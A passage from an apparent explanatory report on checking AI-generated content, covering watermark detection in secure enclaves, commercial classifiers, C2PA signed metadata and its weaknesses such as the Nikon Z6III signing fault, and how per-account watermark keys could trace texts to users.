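An enclave could run any existing detector, whether for text, pictures or recordings, without any change to the marks. This is a big advantage over VOW, which needs a special green-list watermark that has no equivalent for sound. But the provider would give up exclusive control of its key and would have to rely on the chip maker to protect it.

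That protection has failed before. In 2018, researchers used the Foreshadow attack to extract attestation keys from Intel processors with software alone, and Intel issued fixes. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues placed a cheap device between a server's processor and its memory and extracted Intel attestation keys by watching the encrypted traffic. Someone with such a key can fake an attestation and run the program without the protection. Chip makers generally don't promise protection against attacks by people with physical access to the machine.

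It therefore matters who has the machine. If it is in the law firm's office, a determined insider might extract the provider's watermark key, which would compromise the watermark on every text the provider has marked. The provider might read the memo if the machine is in its own data centre. A cloud company with no interest in the key or the memo would be a better host, although the check would then not run on the checker's own machine.

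No AI company appears to offer watermark detection in an enclave. The idea is plausible, since WhatsApp uses enclaves to run AI features on private messages. Enclave detection seems to be the most practical option a provider could build now for checking confidential recordings and pictures.

### Classifiers that need no key

A classifier works without the provider's help. But the best-known classifiers, Pangram and GPTZero, normally run as online services, so the checker sends the file to a different company instead.

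In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), University of Chicago economists Jabarian and Imas compared three commercial classifiers (Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI) with an open-source one on human and AI texts of various genres and lengths. The commercial classifiers did better than the open-source one, which is the kind an organisation can easily run itself. Only Pangram kept its false positive rate at or below 0.5% without missing many more AI texts.

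The more recent tests by Desai and colleagues make local checking look more promising, because Gemini, a general-purpose model, did about as well as Pangram. Gemini runs on Google's computers, but organisations can download other general-purpose models and give them the same instruction. They would have to test how well that works themselves.

Documents from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are good material for such a test, because people almost certainly wrote them. If a classifier flags none of n old documents, its actual false positive rate on documents of that kind is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence). A school with 300 old essays could show only that the rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, the school would need 3,000. The test would not measure how many AI texts the classifier misses.

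*Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (2026) describes a different approach, TTP-Detect, in which a trusted third party looks for the watermark without the key. The third party examines several statistics of a text, since different watermarks leave different traces. This would remove the provider's control over the answer. But watermark designers try to make marked text look normal to anyone without the key, and the better they succeed, the less such a test can find.

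Nvidia's detector for AI-generated video doesn't need a watermark. It gives each frame a score and the whole video a probability, and Nvidia aims it at broadcasters and news agencies. The European Broadcasting Union's news service on verification had mixed results with the demonstration version (EBU, 2026). A newsroom that wants to use the detector on confidential footage should first confirm that it can run the software on its own servers.

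Uploading other people's work has caused trouble in education for years. Students sued the company behind Turnitin, a plagiarism checker, for keeping copies of their essays, and lost their copyright case in a US appeals court in 2009. When Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in 2023, it warned that using another company's detector would raise privacy concerns, because the university wouldn't know what that company did with student data. Lawyers have a stricter duty, and in Formal Opinion 512 (2024) the American Bar Association tells them to get a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a generative AI tool that learns from its inputs. A detector that keeps uploads for training would raise much the same concern.

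### Sending a fingerprint instead

If the check has to happen elsewhere, the checker could send a reduced form of the file. This helps with searches of a provider's log, which compare fingerprints anyway, but not with an ordinary watermark detector, which needs the actual tokens or pixels.

A fingerprint of a text is often an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The text can often be recovered from these numbers, even though they look unreadable. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token passages word for word from their embeddings, and patients' full names from embeddings of clinical notes. One embedding of a long document should reveal less of its wording, but it is also less useful for finding a copied paragraph. Sending the provider's log to the checker would instead put other customers'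 privacy at risk, because the checker might reconstruct what the model wrote for them.

Hashing small pieces of the text is no safer. Suppose a provider designed its green list so that it could work out a colour from the hash of three consecutive tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations, which a fast graphics card could hash within hours. The provider could then look up each hash and join the overlapping pieces into the original text. VOW avoids this because its blinding uses a fresh random number for every piece.

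Picture fingerprints reveal less of the content, but the recipient can still test guesses about which picture was submitted. A recipient who has a copy of a leaked photograph can compute its fingerprint and recognise it when a journalist submits the same fingerprint.

### A hospital, a newsroom and a school

A hospital mostly needs to know what its own AI systems wrote. It can find out without a provider's help by watermarking their output with its own key and logging it on its own servers. The log matters because clinical notes are often short and formulaic, which weakens the watermark. Unlike a provider's log, this one would contain only records that the hospital has to protect anyway. For text from elsewhere, the best remaining choice is a downloaded detection model that the hospital has tested on old notes, and the hospital should treat its result only as a reason to ask the author.

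A newsroom mostly checks pictures and videos of unknown origin, so its own watermark is of little use. If the material is already public, the newsroom loses little by uploading it to the companies' detectors, but it should try several and distrust a negative result. EBU saw Google's detector miss a photograph of a screen showing an AI image, and reports that Reuters found Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after cropping. Leaked material is much harder to check, because a local classifier is the only tool a newsroom can use today without exposing a source. An enclave would help a newsroom more than it would help the hospital or the school.

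A school should probably use a good commercial classifier, with students' names removed and a contract that forbids the company from keeping the essays. Removing names protects students better than it protects a lawyer with a widely read blog, whose writing style could identify them. A watermark detector that anyone can download would be a poor choice for a school, because students could run it too and change a few words at a time until their essays passed.

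## Does signed metadata make gatekeepers unnecessary?

Signed metadata lets anyone check a file on their own computer, without a secret key and without asking the company that made it, so the check itself requires no gatekeeper. But a signature is useful only if the checker has a reason to trust the signer, and somebody has to decide which signers deserve that trust. For C2PA, the main standard, an industry coalition of the same name decides. Its participants include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

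### What a record contains

In version 2.3 of its specification, C2PA (2026) builds a record from these parts:

- Assertions are statements about the file, for example which camera or AI system made it, when, and what edits followed.
- The hard binding is an assertion that contains a hash of the file. The hash leaves out the bytes that the record itself takes up.
- The claim lists all the assertions and gives a hash of each one.
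- The signature covers the claim. The signer is normally a camera, program or online service, not a person.

If someone changes a pixel, the file no longer matches the hard binding. If they replace the hard binding to match the new file, it no longer matches the claim, and if they rewrite the claim as well, the signature check fails.

They could still replace the whole record with one signed with their own key, so the checker needs to know whose key signed it. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular product. The company that issues it, called a certificate authority, has its own certificate, often from a higher authority. The chain ends at an authority on the trust list, which is the list of authorities the checker's tool already trusts. The record includes the intermediate certificates, so the tool can follow the chain without downloading them.

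### One picture, from creation to check

Suppose an AI system makes a picture of a flooded street, a magazine editor crops it, and a reader wants to know where it came from.

1. The AI company's software writes an assertion that an AI system created the picture. It hashes the file, signs the claim and stores the record in the file.
2. The editor opens the picture in a program that supports C2PA. The program checks the existing record and notes the result.
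3. After the crop, the program writes an assertion about the edit and hashes the new file. It keeps the first record, adds its note from step 2 and signs a new claim with its own key.
4. The reader's tool starts with the newest record. It follows the certificate chain to the trust list and uses the program's public key to test the signature.
5. The tool hashes each assertion and compares the results with the claim. Then it hashes the file and compares that with the hard binding.
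6. The tool reads the first record, which identifies the picture as AI-made.

In step 6 the tool can check the AI company's signature, but it can't check whether the first record belonged to this picture, because it doesn't have the uncropped file. It has to rely on the editing program's note, as C2PA acknowledges in its explainer. A dishonest program could therefore attach a real camera's record to an AI picture. This is a good reason for someone to vet editing software as well as cameras.

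All six steps work offline if the reader's tool has a saved copy of the trust list, and C2PA made offline checking a design goal. A law firm could check a photograph this way without anyone else finding out. The firm would need to go online only to fetch assertions stored on a server or to check whether an issuer has since withdrawn a certificate.

Certificates also expire, often long before people stop needing the file. To deal with this, a time-stamping service signs a statement that the signature existed at a certain time, while the certificate was still valid. C2PA keeps a second trust list for these services and promises in its specification that a time-stamped record can be checked indefinitely. This has sometimes failed. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes a picture from a pilot programme of Arizona's Secretary of State that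 passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, though nobody had changed it. The paper attributes such failures partly to expired certificates.

### Where the record gets lost

A screenshot doesn't include the record, and a program that doesn't support C2PA may drop it when saving a picture. Many social media platforms strip it from uploads. Someone who wants to hide that a picture came from an AI system can remove the record in seconds.

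Plain text is harder still, but since version 2.3 C2PA has let software write the record into the text as invisible Unicode characters. These characters survive copying and pasting, according to *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, the documentation of an open-source library. Unicode has 256 of them, so each can carry at most one byte, and a 5,000-byte record adds at least 5,000 invisible characters, even to a three-line email. A short program can delete them all. The hard binding is an exact hash, so the text stops matching as soon as someone corrects a comma or quotes a single paragraph. Several people have probably edited the law firm's memo, so this method can't replace a watermark there.

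A missing record therefore proves nothing. C2PA's answer to whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials is "Maybe." Google wants more cameras to sign ordinary photographs, partly because research cited in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) found that when only AI pictures carry labels, people wrongly assume that unlabelled pictures are real. But signing real photographs could lead people to make the opposite mistake and distrust a genuine picture because an old camera couldn't sign it.

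A valid record doesn't prove that a scene is real either. If somebody photographs an AI picture on a screen, the camera signs the result as a photograph it took, and that record is accurate.

### Looking up a lost record

A provider or publisher can keep a copy of each record in an online database and embed the record's reference number in the picture as an invisible watermark. If someone strips the record, a checker can read the number from the watermark and fetch the copy. C2PA calls this a soft binding. A fingerprint of the picture can serve the same purpose without changing any pixels.

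The recovered record will usually fail the exact hash test because the file has changed, so the checker needs another way to decide whether the picture and the record belong together. A forger could copy the watermark from a real news photograph into a fake one, and the fake would then lead to the real photograph's record. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Awan and Collomosse, 2026) recommends comparing fingerprints of the two pictures as a defence. That makes the attack harder, but the forger can still try to make a fake whose fingerprint is close to the original's.

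The lookup is also much less private than an offline check. The database operator can log who asked, when, and for which reference number, and that number identifies the exact picture. For a journalist with a leaked photograph, this could be as revealing as an upload. If reading the watermark requires a secret key, the journalist has to upload the picture too.

A database could reduce this problem by letting checkers ask for a group of records. If the reference numbers are random and the database holds a billion records, a checker who sends only the first 20 bits of a number gets back about 1,000 records and can pick out the right one privately. At 10 kilobytes per record, the download is about 10 megabytes. Services that check for stolen passwords already work in a similar way.

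### What a record gives away

A record can contain the time, the place, the camera model and a list of edits. It can also include a thumbnail of an earlier version, which may show a person the editor cropped out.

C2PA removed named people from the core standard in version 2.0. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion*, a separate extension, lets a person sign particular assertions under their own name. This is useful for a photographer who wants credit, but it makes involvement hard to deny later.

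A file's record can include someone's name even if nobody chose to add it to that particular file. This is a central concern in *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, a report from the human rights group WITNESS. Masnick (2026) retells one of its scenarios in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*. A documentary filmmaker uses C2PA-enabled software because her distributors require it. When she installs it, she enters her name, email address and country, and the software attaches these details to everything she exports. Later she wants to send reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously, but the file identifies her, even though she hasn't used AI.

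C2PA can reply that adding a record is optional, that it strongly encourages software makers to give creators control over what goes in, and that anyone can redact sensitive assertions. These are good answers for a careful user with well-designed software, but weaker ones for the filmmaker in the scenario, whose distributors require her to use the software and who may not know what it attaches. WITNESS doesn't oppose such records and generally supports transparency rules for AI, but it objects that nobody is required to build in the safeguards. The easiest safeguard would be for the software to leave out account details unless the user adds them to a particular file.

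Redaction also has limits. When an editing program removes an assertion, it adds a note of which one, so a reader knows that a location is missing but not what it was. C2PA forbids programs from redacting the list of edits or the hard binding.

The original signed claim still contains a hash of the removed assertion, which someone could use to check guesses about what the assertion said. A city 10 kilometres across has about 100 million possible positions at a precision of one metre. If the other fields are known, a graphics card could hash all of these in under a second and find the match. The specification provides for adding a salt, a random value of 16 or 32 bytes, to the data before hashing. Anyone guessing the location then has to guess the salt too, which is infeasible as long as the redacting program deletes the salt along with the location.

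Google's Pixel 10 phones avoid this problem another way, by leaving the GPS location outside the part of the file that the signature protects. The owner can then remove the location without breaking the signature, but anyone else can also change the location. Golaszewski and colleagues put a false location into a Pixel picture, and Proofmode Verify, a C2PA checking tool, displayed it without a warning. Under C2PA's rules, the signer isn't responsible for unprotected data. That is reasonable, but most users won't know about this rule if a checking tool shows unsigned data next to signed data, so the tool should at least label the unsigned data.

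### One certificate per photograph

A record can identify a photographer even when it contains no name. If a camera signs every picture with the same key, anyone can see that the pictures came from the same camera. If someone posts wedding pictures under their own name and protest pictures anonymously, the shared key links the protest pictures to their name.

The Pixel 10 uses each key only once. As Lynch and Hanna describe the system, it works like this:

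1. The phone's security chip generates a new pair of keys. The private key never leaves the chip.
2. The phone sends the public key to Google's certificate authority with a signed attestation. It shows that the chip made the key, that the phone and its camera app are genuine, and how recently the software was updated.
3. Google's authority checks the attestation and issues a certificate. It doesn't ask for a user account, so the certificate isn't linked to one.
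4. The camera app signs one picture with the private key and never uses that key again.

The phone can also produce trusted time-stamps without a connection, using a clock that the user can't change.

This solves the problem of linking pictures by their keys. Google also promises that no one, including Google, can use Content Credentials to link a user's pictures. For Google itself, this depends partly on a policy of not logging IP addresses and similar data, and outsiders can't verify that Google follows it. The pictures may also be linkable in other ways. For example, small defects in a camera's sensor leave a pattern that forensic experts can sometimes match between photographs.

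### Proving an edit without showing the original

In the example of the flooded street, the reader had to trust the editing program. A zero-knowledge proof can remove that need. Suppose a newspaper has a camera-signed photograph of a protest and wants to blur a bystander's face. It can't publish the original, and the camera's signature doesn't match the blurred version. The newspaper could instead publish a proof that it has a photograph this camera signed, and that blurring a particular rectangle in it produces the published picture. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the face or trusting the software that blurred it.

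*ZK-IMG* (2022) describes such a system and a use for it with pictures that have to stay secret for a while. Its example is the photograph of President Obama and his staff in the White House situation room during the raid on Osama bin Laden. On the day of the event, a government could publish a hash of such a picture and a proof of the edits, and release the picture itself later. People could then confirm that it hadn't been made up afterwards.

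These proofs take a lot of computation. The first such system, PhotoProof, handled only small images. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) notes that a later one, VerITAS, supports large images but needs a lot of computing power and bandwidth. That paper proposes a signature that needs fewer resources and stays valid after cropping, but it doesn't cover blurring a face.

Awan and Collomosse use zero-knowledge proofs for a smaller task, hiding part of a record while proving something about it. A photojournalist could remove a picture's exact location and still prove that the location is within 50 kilometres of a certain city. On a laptop, the 768-byte proof took 0.64 seconds to make and 0.22 seconds to check. The calculation approximates distance on a globe, and was off by less than 36 metres in 99% of tests at city scale and by less than 7.6 kilometres at continental scale.

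Their measurements also show why proofs about whole pictures are so much harder. Proving a comparison between two lists of 128 numbers took 0.96 seconds. For lists of 2,048 numbers, the proof involved 4,119 equations and took 87 seconds. A 12-megapixel photograph has 36 million colour values. Even if each value needed only one equation and time grew no faster than the number of equations, the same software would need almost nine days. Systems for photo edits therefore have to use more efficient methods.

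The location proof also doesn't seem to check that the hidden location is the one the camera signed. Awan and Collomosse write that the hash in the camera's record ties the two together, but their definition requires only that the hidden location match a fresh commitment, which the person making the proof creates. Checking the location against the camera's hash would normally mean computing a hash such as SHA-256 inside the proof. That takes tens of thousands of equations, and the whole location proof has only 334. With the published version, someone could apparently make a valid proof about an invented location. Adding this check should be possible, but the proof would take longer to make.

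With complete proofs, C2PA would have less reason to vet editing programs, because a dishonest program couldn't produce a valid proof of an edit it hadn't made. The camera would still need a certificate, and someone would still have to decide which edits are acceptable, since a crop can mislead as badly as a fake.

### Who decides whose signature counts

Anyone can create their own key and certificate and use them to sign a well-formed record. A C2PA tool will find that the signature is mathematically valid, but will not report it as trusted unless the certificate leads back to the trust list.

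Before a developer's product can produce trusted signatures, C2PA has to approve it, and then a certificate authority on the trust list has to issue a certificate for it. An authority can join the list if it meets C2PA's certificate policy, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. (The initiative promotes the standard and publishes open-source tools for it.) Until the end of 2025, a developer could buy a certificate from any authority and ask to have it added to an interim list, according to the initiative's *Getting a signing certificate*. Approved products must now use an authority on the official list, so the system is less open than in its first years.

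The approval process, which C2PA calls its conformance programme, covers products that sign and products that check. Each signing product receives one of two assurance levels, based on how well it protects its keys, and the level appears in its certificate. C2PA publishes a list of approved products.

Sources disagree somewhat about how thorough the process is. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), which summarizes a talk about the program, reports that applicants would at first declare their own compliance, because audits were complex and C2PA wanted to start quickly. Golaszewski and colleagues found in April 2026 that approval still rested largely on what applicants reported about themselves, and that nobody examined a product's source code or functions. DigiCert (2026), which sells certificates, describes a technical and security evaluation plus "legal onboarding", and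 compares the process to product certification. These descriptions may be compatible, since an application can take a small developer weeks of work and still give a checker little assurance about the code.

According to C2PA's FAQ, each certificate authority sets its own fees, which may also depend on the assurance level. In *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates*, Grove invites developers held back by cost to contact his company, SSL.com, which is on the trust list. This helps, but the offer depends on one company's goodwill, and developers would still have to do the work of getting approved even if the certificate were free.

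Higher assurance can also favour large companies. The Pixel camera app reached the top assurance level with the help of a Google security chip, and in September 2025 Google said that a mobile app could reach this level only on Android. Google sits on C2PA's steering committee, runs a certificate authority and makes AI systems whose pictures need signing. None of this shows that Google has misused its position, and it may well have built the most secure phone camera. But a rival whose app receives a lower level would have reason to want an independent body to set the requirements.

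C2PA responds to concerns about fairness by calling the programme "risk-based, transparent and unbiased". The public product list is some evidence of transparency. C2PA also has to restrict signing somehow, because if every home-made certificate counted as trusted, anyone could sign an AI picture as a camera original, and the records would be worthless as evidence that a photograph is real.

### What happened when Nikon's cameras signed a fake

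Nikon (2025) introduced C2PA signing for its Z6III camera in a software update on 27 August 2025, and confirmed a fault in it eight days later. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how the photographer Adam Horshack discovered that the camera's multiple-exposure mode would sign a picture from a camera without a certificate. He then generated an AI picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, converted it to Nikon's raw format and got his Z6III to sign an exact copy. The private key hadn't leaked, but the camera still signed a picture that it shouldn't have.

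Nikon suspended the service and told users in September that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. Honest photographers lost their proof too, because Nikon told them the credentials on their pictures were no longer valid. But a forger whose camera already had a certificate could keep signing images by not connecting the camera to Nikon's cloud service.

The invalidation also had little effect on people checking pictures. The C2PA software could look up whether an issuer had revoked a certificate, but the available checking tools didn't do this by default. When Horshack switched the lookup on, his fakes failed the check. Golaszewski and colleagues, who date the revocation itself to November 2025, reported in April 2026 that Adobe's Inspect tool still accepted the signature on such a picture. Another approved tool, Verifieddit, rejected it, but neither showed that Nikon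 had revoked the certificate.

C2PA leaves this lookup optional for a privacy reason. Its rules allow the checker's tool to look up a certificate only through the Online Certificate Status Protocol, which checks one certificate at a time. Whoever runs the service that responds can see who is checking pictures signed with that certificate. Because the Pixel uses each certificate for only one picture, the operator would also know exactly which picture was being checked.

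Golaszewski and colleagues propose a better solution, in which an issuer publishes a list of all its revoked certificates and a tool downloads the whole list and searches it privately. C2PA's specification currently forbids such lists. They could become long if every photograph has its own certificate, but a newsroom could easily download one overnight. A signer can also attach a recent status report to the file. This protects privacy, but the report won't include later revocations.

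One-time certificates make revocation harder in another way. If Google can't link a phone's pictures, it also can't identify the certificates of one hacked phone. It could stop issuing new certificates to that phone, but it would have to revoke a much larger group to cover the old ones, or wait for them to expire.

Golaszewski and colleagues also found that the signature doesn't refer to the time-stamp, so someone can remove the time-stamp and attach another. A new stamp from an honest service would show a later date, which could make an old war photograph look recent.

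They conclude that C2PA achieves none of its security goals and that nobody should yet rely on it for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. The first claim seems too strong. If the signer's key is safe and its software works, the hash check still detects a changed pixel, which is what most users need. The warning against relying on it is more convincing, because people may try hard to forge a record in journalism and the courts. A court should treat a valid signature as one piece of evidence and ask an expert to check separately for revocation.

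According to Golaszewski and colleagues, version 2.3 of the C2PA specification and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of the rest. The most useful next step would be to require revocation checks and allow published revocation lists, neither of which needs new cryptography.

### Small developers and open-source tools

The trust list puts far fewer limits on checking than on signing. The specification is free to use, the trust list is public, and anyone can write a checking tool without C2PA's approval. Volunteers are building one for Drupal, an open-source system for running websites. The tool still needs careful testing, since a mistake can make an untrustworthy file look trusted. TheDropTimes' *Drupal Content Credentials Alpha 2 Tightens C2PA Verification but Leaves Trust Gaps* (2026) reports that the tool's second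 test version fixed several such mistakes but left important limitations.

Organisations of any size can use C2PA's free code, as C2PA says, but signing is harder for open-source projects. A signing program needs a private key that its users can't copy. If the developers put one key into a program that everyone can download and inspect, anyone could extract it and sign fakes. If users build their own version, it is no longer the product that C2PA approved. The project could run an online signing service, but it would have to pay for servers, and users would have to send it at least a hash of each file. On some phones, a small app can use the built-in security chip, as Google encourages Android developers to do.

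Whether a checking tool recognizes the signer matters more for some uses of signed metadata than for others. A small company that labels its pictures as AI-made loses little if the tool reports the signer as unknown, because people seldom have a reason to label a real picture as AI-made, though they might do so to discredit it. A small camera app for human rights workers loses much more, because its users want to prove that their pictures are real, and an unknown signer's signature is poor evidence of that.

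Some checkers can accept issuers that aren't on the official list. In its security guidance for version 2.0, C2PA required every checking tool to recognise the issuers on its list, but allowed specialised tools to add others. A war crimes court could therefore add the certificate of a human rights app that it had examined itself, and check that app's pictures offline like any others. But most readers will use whatever list comes with their browser, phone or social media platform, so they would still see the app's pictures as coming from an unknown signer.

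## Can a mark be used to trace the people who made the content?

A mark can be used to trace people if it differs from one account to another. When a provider uses the same watermark in everything its model writes, a positive result identifies only the model. But a provider can also put an account number into the mark or give every account its own key, and the text can then be traced to a customer. A camera raises a similar problem when it signs all its pictures with the same certificate. Readers can't tell which kind of mark a text carries from the text itself or from a detector that answers only yes or no.

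### How a watermark can lead to an account

Researchers call a watermark "multi-bit" if it carries a message, and a 30-bit message is enough to give each of a billion accounts its own number. The message determines which key or green list the model uses, and the detector recovers the message by finding the key or list that best fits the text.

A "zero-bit" watermark can only be present or absent. According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026), the published version of SynthID-Text is zero-bit, but this doesn't rule out tracing. A provider could give each customer a separate key and find which one generated a text by checking which key matches.

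In *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive*, a position paper accepted at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Aremu, Zhang and Lukas (2026) tested how well this works. They used twelve zero-bit watermarks, nine for text and three for images, and gave each of up to 16 simulated accounts its own key. All the accounts used the same pool of prompts, so the subject matter couldn't reveal which account made an output. An "internal observer", who has every detector and the list of keys, ran all the detectors on each output and named the account with the highest score, or no account if that score was below the key's threshold. With 16 accounts, the observer named the right account for at least 96% of outputs with every watermark.

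There were only 16 accounts, and each key's threshold allowed a 1% false positive rate. If the keys behave independently, a text from a seventeenth account would have about a 15% chance of matching one of the 16. With thousands of accounts, a false match would be almost certain.

A real provider would need much stricter thresholds, and whether it could still trace most passages depends on how strong its watermark is. In the earlier example of a 200-token passage with 140 green tokens, the chance of such a score under any one wrong key was below one in 100 million. Even with a million keys, the chance of a false match would be below 1%. OpenAI's textGrain is weaker, detecting 95% of 400-token psychology passages. If OpenAI gave a million accounts separate keys and wanted a 1% false positive rate overall, it could trace only about 5% of those passages, according to a rough estimate that again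 assumes normally distributed scores. To trace 95%, it would need passages of about 1,300 tokens, or 1,000 words.

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that text, unlike images and video, doesn't have enough room for a strong personalised watermark. That seems right for emails, but it seems to understate the risk of tracing people through long reports, which have more room for a mark.

Claude's watermark may also be weaker than the 96% figure suggests. Nemecek and colleagues ran the public SynthID-Text code on two open models, using the setting that leaves each answer's word probabilities unchanged. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in 39% of 200-token prose passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token ones. Nobody outside Anthropic knows which setting Claude's watermark uses. If a provider's detector can't find the mark in a text, the provider can't use it to trace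 the text to an account.

Separate keys would also treat customers unequally. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) measured false positive rates for 1,000 keys per watermark and found that many had much higher rates than theory predicts. A customer assigned such a key would be more likely to be blamed for someone else's text.

### Tracing without the keys

An "external observer" has no keys and no detector, but can collect texts whose source is known and train a classifier on them. For example, one account's key might make "grey" slightly more likely after "and", while another's might make "overcast" more likely. Nobody would notice this in a single text, but a classifier can learn many such patterns from thousands of texts.

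Aremu and colleagues tried this with one text watermark (the green-list scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues) and one image watermark (Tree-Ring). The classifier had to identify which of 16 accounts had produced an output that wasn't in its training data, so random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

| Outputs tested | Training outputs per account | Correct account named |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 100 | 11.3% |
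| Text | 4,000 | 73.0% |
| Images | 4,000 | 91.0% |

With 4,000 training texts per account, the right account was among the classifier's top three guesses 90% of the time.

Two controls show that the watermark caused this. When the researchers removed the watermark, or gave all 16 accounts the same key, the classifier did little better than guessing.

The threat to an ordinary user seems small for now. Someone who publishes one AI-written text a day would need almost eleven years to produce 4,000, and an observer would have to know they all came from the same account. A company that publishes thousands of AI-written product descriptions under its own name is a more realistic target. Aremu and colleagues assume that the key stays the same, and they didn't test texts that people had paraphrased.

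The settings also made the task easier. In the text experiment, each green list depended on only one preceding token, so the same word pairs repeatedly revealed the account. A watermark based on more preceding tokens should be harder to learn. For Tree-Ring, the accounts differed in the hidden pattern's shape and size and in a secret number, so 91% may be an overestimate for a provider that changes only the number.

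Looking for one person is easier than identifying everyone, but false alarms can still make the result useless. In another test, a classifier recognised all 100 texts from one chosen account but wrongly flagged 48 of 1,500 texts from the other 15. If only 10 of 10,000 anonymous posts came from the target, a classifier with the same error rates would flag all 10, along with about 320 posts by other people. Combining several posts that clearly have the same author might work better, but Aremu and colleagues didn't try this.

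They expect outsiders to learn less from watermarks that preserve the model's word probabilities, though they haven't tested this. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) describes OpenAI's watermark as one of these. However, Han and Hashimoto (2026) point out in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* that such schemes preserve the probabilities only on average over all keys, so text marked with a single fixed key does differ from unmarked text. If an account kept one key for years, its texts could therefore still share a pattern, although the pattern may be too complex for a classifier to learn.

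### Why a provider might want separate keys

If all accounts share one key, neither outsiders nor the provider can trace a text to an account this way, because the detector computes the same score whichever account produced the text.

A provider still has legitimate reasons to give each account its own key. If thousands of scam messages appear on a social network, separate keys would show whether one customer generated them all. They also limit the damage if a key leaks, and let a business have a detector that works only on its own output.

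For the last two purposes, a key for each organisation would usually be enough. A hospital's key, for example, wouldn't show which doctor had requested a text.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI say

Anthropic says that neither its watermark nor the key contains anything about the user. Taken literally, this rules out both account numbers and a separate key for each account. Anthropic also says that the Content Credentials on Claude's files contain no identifying information, which anyone can check by reading the record.

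Rijo reports that OpenAI's text detector doesn't identify the user, and OpenAI says much the same on its help page about its public tool for images and audio. These statements cover only what the tools report, so they would be true even if OpenAI could identify the account internally, although there is no evidence that it uses separate keys.

Outsiders can't confirm either company's account. Nemecek and colleagues go further and say that no external test can distinguish a shared key from separate ones, but that seems too strong given the experiments by Aremu and colleagues. Someone could open two accounts, give both the same few thousand prompts and train a classifier to tell the answers apart. If the classifier succeeded and both accounts used the same model and settings, that would be evidence that the provider was using separate keys.

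If the classifier failed, that would prove much less, because it might be too weak to detect a difference. Desyatirikov's attempt to find Claude's watermark from outside was inconclusive, and telling two watermarks apart is probably harder than finding one. Even a published key that worked on every account's text wouldn't rule out tracing, since a provider could add a second, secret mark that varied by account.

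An auditor would have to see how many keys exist, how the provider assigns them and who holds them. Nemecek and colleagues note that auditors already examine key management in other security-critical systems, but that nobody has this access to AI watermarks. Until someone does, Anthropic's users can't check its assurance.

### Searching stored outputs

A provider that keeps its models' outputs can trace a text without a watermark. It can search its log of them for a match, as Krishna and colleagues proposed in 2023, and identify the customer if each entry also records the account. This works, for example, on the unmarked text that ChatGPT writes for most users outside the EU.

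It also requires the provider to keep a record of every output. So does the later system by Brimhall and colleagues, which proves that the search was honest. A provider could leave the user's account out of the log, but a match would then show only that its model wrote the text. Deleting entries after 30 days would protect users better, but the provider could no longer match older texts.

A shared watermark can make stored outputs more useful to an investigator. The watermark on an anonymous letter may show that Claude was involved. The police would then know which company to ask for account records, even though the mark contains no name.

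Some people argue that watermarks add nothing to surveillance, because providers already log every request. Aremu and colleagues answer that the watermark stays in the text wherever it goes, while logs stay with the provider. This is only partly convincing, because a provider can also search its logs for a text it finds on the internet. Separate keys do add something, because they still work after the provider has deleted the conversations, and the provider can give them to another organisation without sharing anyone's chats.

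### What detector queries reveal

Checking a text can also create a record of who checked it. Anthropic's help page says that organisations have to request access to its text detector, so the company knows which ones use it. If a newspaper submits a leaked memo, Anthropic receives the memo, the newspaper's name and the date. If somebody drafted the memo with Claude and Anthropic still has that conversation, the company has records of both the account that produced the memo and the newspaper that received it.

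Nothing suggests that Anthropic compares these records. But a promise not to compare them doesn't protect a source from a court order, a hacker or a dishonest employee. Anthropic's list of eligible users includes both media organisations and law enforcement, so a newspaper could reasonably ask for a guarantee that investigators will never see its queries.

Storing only a hash of each query wouldn't hide who had checked a document. If a company whose memo leaked obtained the detector's records through a lawsuit, it could hash its own copy and find out which newspaper had checked the memo and when.

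The provider only needs to count queries to enforce a daily limit. To spot someone who submits many small variations of one text, it has to keep the texts or their fingerprints for a while, perhaps a day. The EU Code limits what detection services may keep. A press association could hide a newspaper's name by sending queries on behalf of many newsrooms, and with a protocol such as VOW, the association wouldn't need to see their documents.

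### Sources and anonymous authors

A whistle-blower might use a chatbot to stay anonymous, since asking it to rewrite a complaint should hide some of the writer's habits of style. SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026) describes a model recognising a prolific writer from a short unpublished passage. When she tested it on a private message by someone else, the model got the author wrong but named two of the author's close friends.

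The rewritten complaint would reveal only that the whistle-blower had used Claude if all accounts shared a key, but a separate key for each account could let the provider identify them. The whistle-blower almost certainly wouldn't know about that risk, though they might know about the one they avoided by having the complaint rewritten. In either case the provider may have a copy of the conversation, so a model that runs on the whistle-blower's own computer would be safer than an online chatbot.

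A mark can also reveal information about people who write under their own names. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* warns that if anyone can run a detector, anyone can scan a person's public posts and work out which topics they need AI help with. A scammer could use this to choose a convincing subject for a phishing email. A shared key doesn't prevent this, because the scammer already knows who wrote the posts.

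### A watermark that reveals little about any one text

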